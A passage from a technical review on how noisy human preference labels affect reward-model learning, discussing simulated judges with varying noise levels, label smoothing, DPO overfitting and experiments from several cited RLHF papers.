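Their random answers are equivalent to random flips, since they occur at the same rate whatever the distance between person and item. At 65%, if the random answers are coin tosses, about a third of all answers are wrong, both for people far above an item's difficulty and for people just above it. The Rasch model assumes that errors become rarer the further a person is above an item's difficulty, yet the test did not detect the mismatch, probably because so much randomness left too little pattern to detect. When all the answers are coin tosses, the model fits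 trivially, with everyone at the same ability. A good fit between the Bradley–Terry model and a set of noisy labels is therefore weak evidence that the judges' errors depend on the gap.

Heine and Heene drew the simulated abilities and difficulties from a normal distribution, so there were real distances between them, even though the error-free answers didn't reveal them. The random answers added no information about those distances. The simulation therefore doesn't show that the trait itself is only an ordering.

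Michell recommends more demanding tests, which look at comparisons that order alone can't settle, such as whether an able person is more likely to solve a hard item than a weaker person is to solve an easy one. Borsboom and Zand Scholten are more sympathetic to the Rasch model. In *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008), they agree that fitting the model doesn't automatically establish this kind of measurement, though they think it could in principle.

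A similar test works for judges and needs no assumption about the exact curve. Suppose a judge prefers A to B more consistently than D to E, and B to C more consistently than E to F. If his consistency depends only on the gap, he must also prefer A to C more consistently than D to F. A clear failure would show that something besides the gap affects his errors. With several judges, the developer must give every pair to the same mix of people, because a change of judges could also cause a failure. Similarly, Borsboom and Mellenbergh point out that test items with different slopes can fail Michell's conditions even if ability is a real quantity.

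Passing this test would show that the judge's errors track some quantity, but that quantity might be how easy a difference is to see. Reward modelling has an advantage over mental testing here. Michell complains that no psychological theory explains what it would mean for one item to need exactly twice as much ability as another. Decision theory gives amounts of reward a meaning through choices between gambles.

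A developer can therefore measure some gaps by asking judges about gambles or trade-offs, and check whether error rates on ordinary comparisons give the same gaps. If they don't, as might happen with Whitfill and Slocum's spelling error and dangerous health advice, the error rates probably measure how visible a fault is rather than how much it matters.

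## Simulated judges whose noise level the learner knows

A developer who has only preference labels can't easily check how the judges' errors arise. In a simulation, the experimenter decides how the judges err and can tell the learner. Barnett and colleagues and Freedman and colleagues used simulations of this kind to study which judges a learner should ask. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) used similar simulations of people whose actions a robot observes. All three papers argue that a less rational person can teach the learner more. The learner in each also has a lot of help, because it knows the correct formula for people's errors, updates its beliefs exactly or almost exactly by Bayes' rule, and chooses from only a small set of candidate rewards.

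### One judge for each question

Barnett and colleagues simulate a system that learns to recommend restaurants. Each restaurant has cleanliness and spiciness scores from 1 to 10 and is either vegan-friendly or not. Its value is a weighted sum of these three features, with weights between −10 and 10. The learner starts by assigning equal probability to every combination of weights on a grid. The 21 available judges all share the true weights but differ in β, which runs from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.2. At each of 100 steps, the simulation draws two random restaurants and the learner picks one judge to compare them. The simulation runs 100 times, with new true weights each time.

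For each of the 21 judges, the learner computes the probability of each of the two possible answers and what it would believe after each one. It then picks the judge whose answer would leave its belief with the smallest expected error. Suppose the learner is certain that A is better than B, and the gap is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. The variance of its belief about the gap is 0.56. One label from a β = 1 judge would lower the expected variance to 0.51, one from a β = 2 judge to 0.49 and one from a β = 4 judge to 0.53. A perfect judge's label would leave it at 0.56. Of these four, the learner would pick the β = 2 judge.

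This rule beat three simpler strategies: always asking the judge with the largest β, asking a random judge, and always asking the judge with β = 1, a value other work often assumes. It had lower error by both squared distance and log loss. The average β of the chosen judges fell over the 100 steps, as the learner moved from finding the order to measuring the gaps.

Apart from the judge who chose at random (β = 0), even the noisier judges in this experiment were very accurate. The root-mean-square gap between two random restaurants is about 30, and at that gap the noisiest of these judges (β = 0.2) erred only once in 400 comparisons. The ideal judge for measuring a gap of 30 would have β = 0.08, but the panel had no judge with β between 0 and 0.2.

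Random pairs also include narrow gaps, where judges make more errors. Over all pairs, the β = 0.2 judge picks the worse restaurant roughly 11% of the time, the β = 1 judge about 2% and the β = 4 judge about 0.6%. The disagreement rates in real annotation projects suggested that a typical annotator is right 76% to 87% of the time, so the noisiest useful judge here is slightly better than one. The experiment mostly compares very good judges with nearly perfect ones.

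The learner also gains information from the judges' errors. Barnett and colleagues prove that with unlimited random pairs, the learner's belief converges on the true weights as long as every judge has a positive, finite β. In the proof, a noisy judge's label can count against a wrong set of weights whenever those weights imply a different gap between the two restaurants, while a perfect judge's label can do so only when the weights reverse the restaurants' order.

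That second condition is fairly easy to meet, because almost any two sets of weights with different proportions will produce different orders for some pair. A perfect judge can therefore reveal the proportions, just as he could reveal the trade-off between accuracy and clarity, but he can't reveal the overall scale.

The scale of the weights accounts for little of the initial uncertainty. Before any labels, the average squared distance between the learner's best guess and the true weights is 100. If the learner knew the proportions exactly but not the scale, the average would be about 6. That remaining error would not affect its recommendations, because the best restaurant is the same at any scale. The experiment measures the learner's error in the weights, including their scale, but doesn't test its recommendations. It therefore shows that judges with lower β can help a learner estimate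 weights, but not that they lead to better choices.

### Choosing the questions as well

The restaurant pairs were random, but Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let the learner choose the pair and the judge together. They prove that the judge with the largest β is not always the most informative. At each step, their learner picks the pair and judge that most increase the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which shrinks the volume of the region where the true weights probably lie.

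In the main simulation, outputs have five features and there are five types of question. Each of the 20 judges has a separate β for each type, drawn at random between 0 and 2. The learner collects 1,000 labels and can choose from 10,000 pairs.

| What the learner chooses | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|
| Neither (both random) | 3.30 |
| Judges only | 2.16 |
| Pairs only | 1.48 |
| Both | 1.25 |

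Choosing the pairs helped more than choosing the judges, which fits the earlier argument that a learner with well-chosen pairs has less need of judges whose errors are informative.

Liu and colleagues also varied the range of β, and the learner did better when the maximum was 3 than when it was 2 or 1. They attribute this to the wider choice of judges, but a simpler explanation is that raising the maximum brings some judges closer to the ideal β. The average gap in their simulation works out at about 0.26, so the ideal β for a typical pair is about 9, and all of their judges are noisier than that. None of the methods they compare always asks the least noisy judge, so the simulation doesn't test whether a noisier one would have been better. The theorem is sound, but whether it matters in a given project depends on how wide the gaps are.

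### Judges with prices

Freedman and colleagues study a learner that has to act while it learns. At each step it either takes an action, which earns a reward it can't see, or pays a judge to compare two randomly chosen items. They call this problem a hidden utility bandit, after the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts.

Their main example is a system that recommends conferences to a PhD student. To the student, a paper about applications is worth 8, one about benchmarks 5 and one about theory 1. At one conference, 80% of the papers are about applications and 20% about theory, so the average paper is worth 6.6. At another, 20% are about applications and 80% about benchmarks, so the average is 5.6. If application papers were worth only 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be the better choice. The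 student ranks the three kinds of paper in the same order in both cases, so the system has to learn how much more one kind is worth than another.

The system can ask three professors, with β of 0, 0.01 and 50. When it asks one, it gives up only that day's recommendation. Freedman and colleagues write that asking the β = 0.01 professor will sometimes be more informative than asking the β = 50 one.

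A noisier professor can be more informative, but this one is far too noisy. He prefers application papers to benchmark papers 50.75% of the time if the gap is 3, and 50.25% of the time if it is 1. Measuring the gap with a standard error of 1 takes about 40,000 of his labels, but each simulated run lasts only 1,000 steps. A thousand of his labels would provide less than 0.02 bits of information about whether the gap is 1 or 3. The β = 50 professor's labels wouldn't help either, because in practice he would always prefer the application paper, whichever the gap was. A professor with β = 0.8 could measure a gap of 3 with the same standard error using about 20 labels.

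The learner in these experiments plans several steps ahead by simulating what might happen after each action, whereas the restaurant learner considers only the next label. Freedman and colleagues ran it 25 times on each of 20 versions of the conference problem. It earned more reward than the alternatives and estimated the value of each kind of paper most accurately. A version that could decide when to ask but got a random professor each time did much worse and usually failed to find the best conference.

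These results show that choosing the judge helps, but they are weak evidence for choosing a noisy one. The learner can learn almost nothing from the β = 0.01 professor in 1,000 steps, so the benefit must have come almost entirely from asking the β = 50 professor and avoiding the other two. His labels give the order, from which the learner can infer a lot here because the simulation allows only a limited set of values for each kind of paper.

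The comparison with simpler methods is hard to interpret. These methods explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 steps, estimated the values from the β = 0.01 professor's labels, and then kept recommending the conference that looked best. They found the right one about twice as often as random recommendations did, which is much better than a couple of hundred near-random labels should allow. The paper doesn't explain this result.

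Freedman and colleagues also set a price for asking each professor a question. As prices rose, the learner asked fewer questions and took longer to find the best conference, but its total reward fell only slightly.

The second example offers a better case for noisy judges. The judges are three kinds of COVID-19 test in a trial of two vaccines, and the learner must learn how bad different symptoms are as signs of infection. Having no symptoms is worth 8, a cough 3 and a fever 0.5, so the gap between a cough and a fever is 2.5 and the gap between no symptoms and a cough is 5. The last two columns of the table give the approximate number of tests needed to measure each gap with a standard error of 1, according to the Fisher formula.

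| Test | β | Price | Gap of 2.5 | Gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom survey | 0.36 | $1.20 | 38 | 63 |
| Antigen test | 1.32 | $42 | 17 | 420 |
| RT-PCR test | 2.54 | $62 | 89 | 51,000 |

The most accurate and expensive test is the worst of the three for measuring either gap. The survey is best for the wider gap. For the narrower gap, the survey needs about twice as many tests as the antigen test but costs about $45 in total, compared with about $700 for the antigen test.

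In the simulation, the learner identified the better vaccine and ran few tests. A strategy that gave treatments at random earned slightly more because it never paid for a test, but it never learned which vaccine was better. The methods that explored for a fixed period also found the better vaccine but spent much more on tests.

The values of β in this example are doubtful. Freedman and colleagues took the published sensitivity of each test, the share of infections it detects, and calculated the β that would produce it. But we can't tell from a single sensitivity figure whether a test errs less often when the gap in value is wider. If it misses infections at the same rate whatever the symptoms, its errors are random flips.

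### Demonstrations by irrational people

Chan and colleagues study demonstrations, where the learner infers what a person wants from how the person acts. They generated 20 random decision problems, each with 10 states and two actions per state. Each action leads to one of two next states at random. Three of the states carry rewards, each with four possible values, which makes 64 candidate combinations of rewards. The learner is given 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and an exact model of how the simulated person makes decisions.

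The simulated people have eight kinds of irrationality, which the experimenters can make stronger or weaker. An optimist, for example, overestimates the chance of good outcomes. A myopic person ignores rewards that are far away. A person with Boltzmann noise, like a Bradley–Terry judge, is more likely to choose a better action than a worse one. A person with prospect bias feels losses more than gains and cares less about each extra unit of either.

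With enough data, every kind of irrationality except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the learner did better than with a perfectly rational person. After 30 steps, the most informative person was an optimist, followed by one who treated all the possible results of an action as almost equally likely, then one with Boltzmann noise at β = 10. Many other strengths made learning harder, especially the extreme ones. Chan and colleagues compared the best strength of each kind with rational behaviour, so their result doesn't show that irrationality usually helps the learner.

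Of the eight irrationalities, only Boltzmann noise involves random errors. The other seven are consistent biases, and they help for a different reason. In a driving simulation, a driver wants to move into the next lane between two slower cars, and the learner must work out which of four weights he gives to speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges in much the same way whatever the weight. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead merges if he cares little about speed, but goes off the road to overtake if he cares a lot.

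The learner gained about 1.0 bit out of a possible 2 from the driver who planned three steps ahead, 0.8 bits at five steps and 0.006 bits at seven. Chan and colleagues also tried a second learning method that produces a single best estimate of the reward. A car that drove by that estimate achieved 94% of the best possible score when the estimate came from the three-step driver, 98% with the five-step driver and 86% with the seven-step driver. The benefit therefore carried over to the car's driving, though the differences were smaller.

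The far-sighted driver is uninformative because his preference for speed doesn't change how he drives on this road. On another road, it might determine which lane he takes. As with preference labels, a better question can provide the information that a helpful mistake would. But real observers often can't choose the road, and then it helps if the driver has a bias they know about.

Chan and colleagues prove that the advantage of Boltzmann noise over rational behaviour can be arbitrarily large. A person repeatedly chooses between an action worth nothing and one worth θ, where θ is a whole number from 1 to N. A rational person always takes the second action, so his behaviour carries no information about θ. A person with Boltzmann noise takes it with probability σ(βθ), which is different for every θ. An observer who knows this probability exactly can therefore work out θ, however large N is.

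This is the two-teacher example with θ as the reward gap, and it has the same weakness. The proof assumes that the observer knows the exact probability, which would take unlimited observations to learn. With β = 1 and θ a whole number from 1 to 4, one choice provides about 0.07 bits of the 2 bits needed to identify θ. Telling θ = 9 from θ = 10 with 95% accuracy takes well over 100,000 choices.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, by Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), extends the contrast to people who are still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. If an observer knows only that the viewer's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, the most it can learn is which film he should watch. If it knows that his choices settle into a Boltzmann pattern with a particular β, it can also learn how much he likes each film, up to a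 constant.

Imperfect people can reveal how much better one option is than another even if their errors aren't random, provided the observer knows how imperfect they are. If a driver's route takes at most five minutes longer than the best one, then no other route can be more than five minutes faster than his. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) builds a method on this idea. The learner is given a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour, and it keeps only the rewards that respect every limit. With enough varied demonstrators, it can recover the rewards that make the best behaviour optimal, even if nobody demonstrates anything close to that behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) similarly finds that adding worse demonstrators to a perfect one can greatly reduce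 the number of rewards that fit. Both results depend on knowing the limits, which are easier to assume than a complete formula for people's errors but still hard to establish.

### When the learner has the wrong model

Chan and colleagues also tested a learner that was wrong about how people err. It assumed Boltzmann noise at β = 10, but the people it observed had other irrationalities. It often did so badly that it would have done better to ignore their behaviour and keep its initial beliefs. The harm from the wrong model was much larger than the differences between one irrationality and another.

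In one example, a small grid has a large reward far away and a small one nearby. A myopic person walks to the small reward because he doesn't look far enough ahead to consider the large one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann noise infers that the small reward is nearly as valuable as the large one, since a person with that kind of noise would rarely pass up a much larger reward. More demonstrations would only strengthen this mistaken inference.

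A roughly correct model of the person's irrationality was often good enough. In many cases the learner still did much better than with the Boltzmann assumption when it assumed the right kind of irrationality but the wrong strength. It also did better even when it confused two forms of myopia, one where the person looks only a fixed number of steps ahead and one where the person gives less and less weight to later rewards.

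For preference labels, the parameter β sets the noise level. Developers would have to estimate it, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that a fitted β works better than a default value when people are very noisy.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much a small error in the learner's model of human behaviour affects the reward it infers. The first theorem shows that, for any dataset in which people choose from a continuous range of actions, people could behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still lead the learner to a badly wrong reward. The construction is artificial, since it changes people's behaviour at the actions in the dataset and nowhere else.

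Their second theorem rules out such cases by requiring the logarithm of each choice's probability to curve downwards by at least some amount c as the reward changes. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the error in the model. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far apart two probability distributions are. In simulated grids and a spacecraft-landing game, Hong and colleagues find that small errors in the model don't lead to large errors in the reward, including with data from real players.

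For a Bradley–Terry judge and an unknown gap, c is the smallest Fisher information a label can carry over the range of possible gaps. If gaps can be as wide as 2, the multiplier 2/c is about 30 for a β = 2 judge, 370 for a β = 4 judge and 280,000 for a β = 8 judge. These are upper bounds, and the true errors may be far smaller. Still, they suggest an advantage of noisier judges that none of the simulations was designed to measure. A tiny mistake about why a judge errs can change the estimated gap a lot if he errs only a few times in 10,000, but changes it less if he errs 10% of the time.

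## Training reward models on noisy and on error-free labels

Unlike the learners in those simulations, a neural reward model isn't given each judge's β and doesn't track how probable each candidate reward is. An optimiser adjusts the model's weights to lower the logistic loss on the labels. If the labels contain no errors, no particular gap between scores minimises that loss, so the details of training determine how far apart the scores end up. Even so, noisier labels train worse models in most experiments that vary the noise. But those experiments mainly measure whether a model ranks outputs correctly, and some add errors that carry no information about the size of the gap.

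### A loss with no lowest point

For one pair of outputs, A and B, g is the gap between the model's scores for them. The table shows the average loss per label when every label favours A and when 73% do.

| Gap g | Loss if all labels favour A | Loss if 73% favour A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1.10 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 2.16 |

The model trained on the mixed labels settles at a gap of about 1, where the loss is lowest, but with the error-free labels a wider gap always gives a lower loss.

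The size of the gap then depends on how long training lasts. Suppose the optimiser adjusts the gap directly, starting from zero with a step size of 0.1. The gap reaches about 2.2 after 100 steps, 4.6 after 1,000 and 6.9 after 10,000, whether A is barely better than B or vastly better.

Developers often add a penalty that discourages extreme values, and with error-free labels this penalty determines the estimated reward gap. If the penalty equals λ times the squared gap, error-free labels give a gap of 1.2 for λ = 0.1, 2.8 for λ = 0.01 and 4.7 for λ = 0.001. The mixed labels give 0.52, 0.90 and 0.98 for the same values of λ, so a weaker penalty brings the estimate closer to the value the labels support.

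The same thing happens with any number of pairs. If a reward model orders every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores widens every gap and lowers the loss on every label. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for labels that also record how strongly the judge prefers an output. If some model fits all such labels, scaling it up always lowers the loss, so no finite model is best. When they trained without a penalty, the cut-offs between levels of preference strength kept growing, as the theorem predicts.

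Training on error-free labels can also lose the relative sizes of the gaps between outputs. Suppose three outputs are worth 3, 1 and 0, the reward model can give each any score, and a perfect judge compares every pair equally often. The labels only rank the outputs, with nothing to place the middle one closer to either end, so training from equal scores puts it exactly halfway between the others. The same would happen if the top output were worth 300. A judge with β = 1 would favour the better output 88% of the time when the gap is 2, 73% when it is 1 and 95% when it is 3, and the loss on those labels would be lowest when the model's scores had the true gaps.

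When comparisons are more varied, fewer reward functions fit the labels, as with the restaurant weights. Lee and colleagues plotted the rewards a model learned from an error-free simulated teacher against the true rewards for two robot tasks. The learned and true rewards differed in scale, partly because the researchers confined the model's output to a fixed range, but their rises and falls matched reasonably well. Each label compared the total reward of two clips of behaviour, so the data contained many different trade-offs.

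### Direct preference optimisation and label smoothing

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on preference labels with the same logistic loss. Its score for an output is τ · ln(p/p₀), where p is the trained model's probability of writing that output and p₀ is the starting model's. The constant τ is supposed to control how far the trained model drifts from the starting model.

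Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often and τ is 1. If 73% of labels favour A, the loss is lowest when the trained model writes A about 2.7 times as often as B. If every label favours A, the loss keeps falling until the model never writes B at all. That end point is the same whatever τ is and however much worse B is. Sun and colleagues credit Azar and colleagues (2023) with warning that DPO can overfit badly when preferences are deterministic. A separate reward model offers some protection, because stopping its training early keeps its scores finite, and the drift penalty can then restrain the language model as intended.

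Label smoothing is a common way to stop scores from growing. The developer replaces the target of 100% for the chosen output with a slightly lower one, 1 − ε. The loss is then lowest at

g = ln((1 − ε)/ε),

which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and 4.6 for ε = 0.01. This makes the gap finite, but it pushes every pair towards the same gap. On average, smoothing by 10% gives the same loss as flipping a random 10% of the labels. A learner can't gain information by garbling its own data, so smoothing can make training more stable but can't recover the size of a difference. Lee and colleagues also tried it as a defence against wrong labels and found that it didn't help.

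Some developers smooth labels by different amounts depending on how strong the annotator's preference was. Afsharrad and colleagues describe one scheme with targets of 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%. These targets correspond to gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6, so the developer has in effect chosen the gaps by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues object that nobody has a principled way to choose them, and propose learning the cut-off points from the data.

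### Noisy labels that a model can memorise

Labeling errors keep the reward model's scores finite only if the model can't fit the errors. In most preference datasets each pair has a single label, so no pair has conflicting labels. A linear reward model with d features can usually fit up to about 2d random labels perfectly, and a large neural network can fit far more. If the network trains for long enough, it can learn the wrong labels along with the right ones, and the gaps between its scores then keep growing as they would with a perfect judge.

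Afsharrad and colleagues' results suggest that this happens with human labels. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer2, a dataset with about 8,700 training comparisons, using the plain logistic loss. On a separate benchmark, the model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, by 3.8 points on average and by as much as 20. At a gap of 3.8 points, the model gives the wrong answer a 98% probability of being the better one, and at 20 points that probability is almost 100%.

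Their own method, which uses the strength labels, made 282 errors, with an average gap of 0.5 and none above 2.5. They describe this as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors. That figure probably overstates the improvement, because the method penalises large cut-off points and so may use a smaller unit. The fall in the number of errors is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the unit.

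They also tested gap sizes directly. They took a model trained with a logistic loss that gives more weight to strong preferences, and used the training pairs to work out which gap sizes correspond to each of seven strength levels. The gaps then predicted the annotator's answer to within one level for 69% of training pairs but only 37% of new ones. For their own method, the figures were 96% and 73%. Overfitting is a likely reason for both drops, since a model's gaps on pairs it has memorised are a poor guide to its gaps on other pairs.

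Even a noisy judge can favour the same side in nearly every comparison if that side is much better. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a flawed, hand-written reward and learn a correction to it. In one task, a robot has to water tomatoes on a small grid. A simulated judge with β = 1 compares the robot's current behaviour with that of a mediocre reference robot that waters only some of the plants. Early in training, the judge nearly always prefers the reference robot, so the plain logistic loss keeps raising the reward for its moves. The robot then learns to copy the reference robot and never tries watering the other tomatoes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fixed this with two penalties. One discourages corrections where the original reward already ranked the pair correctly, and the other discourages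 raising the reward of the preferred behaviour.

### What to expect from random pairs

A judge who is right 92% of the time is best for measuring a single gap of known size. Training sets contain many gaps of different sizes, so this figure needs adjusting. The adjustment assumes that the gaps follow a bell curve centred on zero, as they would if the developer drew both outputs at random and their values followed a bell curve. It also assumes that the reward model already has the gaps in the right proportions and only their overall scale remains to be estimated. Averaging the Fisher information over all the gaps then gives the following.

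| Labels that are right | Information per label about the scale |
|---|---|
| 67% | 0.14 |
| 78% | 0.24 |
| 82% | 0.25 |
| 87% | 0.23 |
| 95% | 0.12 |
| 97% | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0 |

The best judge is now right only about 82% of the time, because random pairs include many near-ties, which even a sharp judge often gets wrong. The peak is also broad, and the accuracies implied by disagreement rates in real projects, 76% to 87%, all fall close to it. Ordinary annotators therefore already seem about noisy enough for learning the scale from random pairs.

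The choice of judge matters less with a large dataset. If a judge is right 95% of the time, 40,000 labels determine the scale to within about 1.4%, compared with about 1.0% for the ideal judge. The difference could matter more in a model with thousands of weights, because each label then has to help estimate many of them.

### Training with a third of the labels reversed

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* tests how much a language model's outputs improve as the reward model trains on more labels. A 70-billion-parameter reward model serves as the true reward and labels pairs of outputs. Smaller reward models, with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, learn from those labels. The training data consist of 1,000 prompts with 300 pairs each, or 300,000 labels in all, and each small model trains on every label once.

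In the noiseless version, the output with the higher true reward always wins. In the noisy version, which covers only the two smaller sizes, a Bradley–Terry judge with β = 1 picks the winner, which changes 33.6% of the labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* measures success on 128 new prompts. For each prompt, the small model picks the best of up to 8,192 outputs, and the large model scores the chosen output.

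With both kinds of label, the best improvement grew roughly as the square root of ln M, where M is the number of labels. For the smallest model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation without noise and 95.1% with it. For the next size up, it explained 98.9% and 96.3%. These percentages suggest that the growth has a similar shape in both cases, but they don't measure how much the noise reduces the reward.

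The accompanying theorem gives the same upper limit on improvement for noisy and noiseless labels. It also shows that, for one constructed set of comparisons, the loss from noise becomes negligible as the data grow. This set includes every pair within one group of outputs, and each output is ranked by its share of wins, so the judge's mistakes average out. According to the paper, a real model probably needs more labels before this happens.

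The square-root-log rule also implies that this kind of test is not very sensitive. The square root of ln M rises from 2.53 at 600 labels to 3.55 at 300,000. Discarding half of the 300,000 labels would lower it to 3.45, undoing only a tenth of that rise. If noise acts like a loss of labels, it could waste half the information in a large dataset and barely affect the result.

The experiment also leaves out moderate noise, comparing only a perfect judge with one who is right on 66% of random pairs. The second judge is noisier than the best judge even for learning the scale, and he is far worse for learning the order.

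### Varying β

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues varied the noise in the tomato task with a temperature, T, which is 1/β. Raising T from 1 to 1.1 had no effect, but raising it to 2 made the robot perform worse. A judge who labels a pair correctly 90% of the time at T = 1 does so 88% of the time at T = 1.1 and 75% of the time at T = 2, so the smaller change was too slight to reveal much.

Theory predicts the harm from the larger change. On such a pair the judge is already near the 92% optimum at T = 1, so doubling T halves the information in his label about the gap and makes the label less likely to rank the pair correctly. More noise could help only on pairs with much wider gaps. If the judge is right 99.9% of the time at T = 1, doubling T makes his label about seven times as informative about the gap's size. The paper describes no judges with T below 1, so it can't show whether the original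 judge was better than a near-perfect one.

Sun and colleagues tested a wider range of noise levels. They collected outputs from six language models on two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They used an existing reward model as the true reward and generated 40,000 labels from it at each of six values of β between 0.5 and 10. The share of wrong labels fell from 38% at the lowest β to 5% at the highest. They then trained small neural networks on these labels to score outputs, and used each network to select the highest-scoring of 500 outputs for each new prompt.

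The chosen outputs got worse as the labels got noisier, by an amount that depended on the training method. Besides the usual Bradley–Terry loss, Sun and colleagues tried a classifier that predicts from a single output whether it won its comparison. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifiers' performance fell less as errors became more common. A developer with noisy annotators may therefore benefit from changing the loss as well as the annotators.

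They also changed the gaps between paired outputs while keeping β at 1. For each prompt, they scored ten outputs and paired either the middle two or the best and the worst. On a bell curve, the middle two are about 0.25 standard deviations apart on average, and the best and worst about 3.1. If the standard deviation is 1, the judge labels 56% of the middle pairs and 96% of the extreme pairs correctly.

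Reward models trained on the middle pairs often failed to improve the outputs at all. Comparing outputs written for different prompts, which usually differ more in value, helped these models a great deal, but it helped much less when the pairs already contained the best and worst outputs. Widening the gap in value between two outputs affects a judge's accuracy in the same way as raising β, so these results agree with the β sweep. Cleaner labels are better when the aim is to pick the best output.

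### Replacing labels at random

Afsharrad and colleagues corrupted the human labels in HelpSteer2. They either replaced a share of the labels with random draws from the seven strength levels, which run from "much worse" to "much better", or moved labels up or down by one level. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model each time and measured how often it ranked pairs correctly on two benchmarks.

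| Labels changed | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, random | RewardBench, one level | RM-Bench, one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 65.4% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% | 82.8% | 67.3% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% | 82.9% | 66.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% | 80.8% | 65.5% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% | 84.6% | 64.7% |

With 25% random replacement, accuracy doesn't suffer on RM-Bench but falls by nearly four points on RewardBench, although the paper's summary is that this much replacement does no harm. The drop could be chance, since the one-level results vary by about as much with no clear pattern. The decline at 50% and beyond is less likely to be chance.

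Random replacement also reverses fewer labels than it replaces. For any given pair, three of the seven levels point the right way, three point the wrong way and one is a tie. Replacing a quarter of the labels therefore reverses only about 11% of all labels, and replacing half reverses about 21%.

None of this noise could have helped. Random replacement does not depend on the gap, so it is a form of garbling, and the original labels already contained the annotators' mistakes. The one-level changes never reverse a preference, though they can turn a slight preference into a tie. Even when every label was changed this way, the model ranked pairs about as well as before. It also predicted the strength of uncorrupted preferences about as accurately, presumably because upward and downward errors cancelled out across similar pairs.

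### Ties in B-Pref

Labeling errors also hurt performance in B-Pref, but on its hard walking task, a teacher who marked nearly equal clips as ties got better results than one who always picked the better clip. Lee and colleagues scored each method by the true reward the trained robot earned, as a share of what it earned when trained directly on the true reward.

Ties may have helped because of how the logistic loss treats them. A tie sets a target of 50% for each clip, so the loss is lowest when the two clips' scores are equal. If the clips share features with others, the tie also stops the model from inflating the scores of those features. But a teacher who skipped some comparisons also beat the one who always named the winner, so this can't be the whole explanation.

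Lee and colleagues also compared ways of choosing 2,000 questions for the teacher who marks ties. The best methods selected the pairs whose outcome the reward model predicted with the least certainty. The teacher marked more ties among these pairs than among those chosen by other methods, but the resulting robots still performed better.

### Which errors are worth removing

The logistic loss is a strong reason to remove slips of the hand. When the model already scores two outputs 4 apart, a label that agrees with the model pushes the gap wider with a force of 0.018, while a label that disagrees pushes it back with a force of 0.982. One wrong label therefore cancels about 55 right ones, which is why even rare slips, as in the earlier example, shrink a model's estimate of a wide gap so much.

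Removing a judge's honest mistakes makes the estimated reward gap too large. Suppose a judge with β = 1 compares a pair whose true gap is 1. If a developer deletes half of the judge's wrong answers, the estimated gap rises to 1.7. If the developer deletes all of them, or keeps only the majority answer, no finite gap fits the labels.

A developer can often tell a slip from the judge's ordinary noise by how surprising the label is. Suppose the judge has β = 1 and slips 1% of the time. When he picks the worse output on a pair with a gap of 8, the chance that he slipped is about 97%. On a pair with a gap of 1, it is about 3%. A sensible filter would therefore remove labels that contradict a very confident prediction and keep disagreements on close pairs. It would still fail where the model is confidently wrong, which can happen, since misranked pairs had gaps of up to 20.

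Accounting for slips in the loss is less drastic than deleting labels. If the developer builds in a 1% chance that any answer is randomly flipped, a contradictory label on a pair with a gap of 8 produces a gradient of about 0.03 instead of nearly 1. Labels on close pairs keep almost all their influence. Unlike label smoothing, this doesn't push every pair towards the same gap, but the developer has to know or estimate the slip rate.

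### Scores that reward the right order

Benchmark accuracy and best-of-N sampling depend only on the order of the scores, so these tests can't measure how well a reward model has learned the size of the gaps between scores. That is the only thing a noisier judge might teach better.

A trained robot's return is a better test of whether the reward model has learned how much better one behaviour is than another, because the robot has to weigh a gain at one step against a loss at another. But in B-Pref and the tomato task, noisy labels also give the model wrong information about which behaviour is better. A robot that learned the wrong order will do badly however well it judges the sizes of the differences, so these experiments can't separate the two effects.

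None of these studies reports how closely a reward model's gaps match the true ones as a judge's β changes. Afsharrad and colleagues come closest with their predictions of strength, but they vary random corruption, not β. Sun and colleagues' set-up could be used to test this, since the true reward of every output is known. If the gaps in their data follow a bell curve, the 5% error rate at β = 10 implies that the best β for learning the scale is a little under 3. A label from a judge with β = 3 should then carry about twice as much information about the scale as one from a judge with β = 10, even though the sharper judge's labels are better for picking outputs.

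## How human raters err, and what happens when they are asked for strength

A judge's errors reveal the size of a reward gap only if they become rarer as the gap widens. People who compare AI outputs seem to err this way, but the evidence is limited, and their errors also depend on how easy a difference is to notice. A developer can't separate these two influences using labels alone, but can instead ask judges how much better one output is, or record how long they take to decide. In theory, both methods work best with accurate judges, which removes much of the reason to prefer noisy ones.

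### Agreement and stated strength

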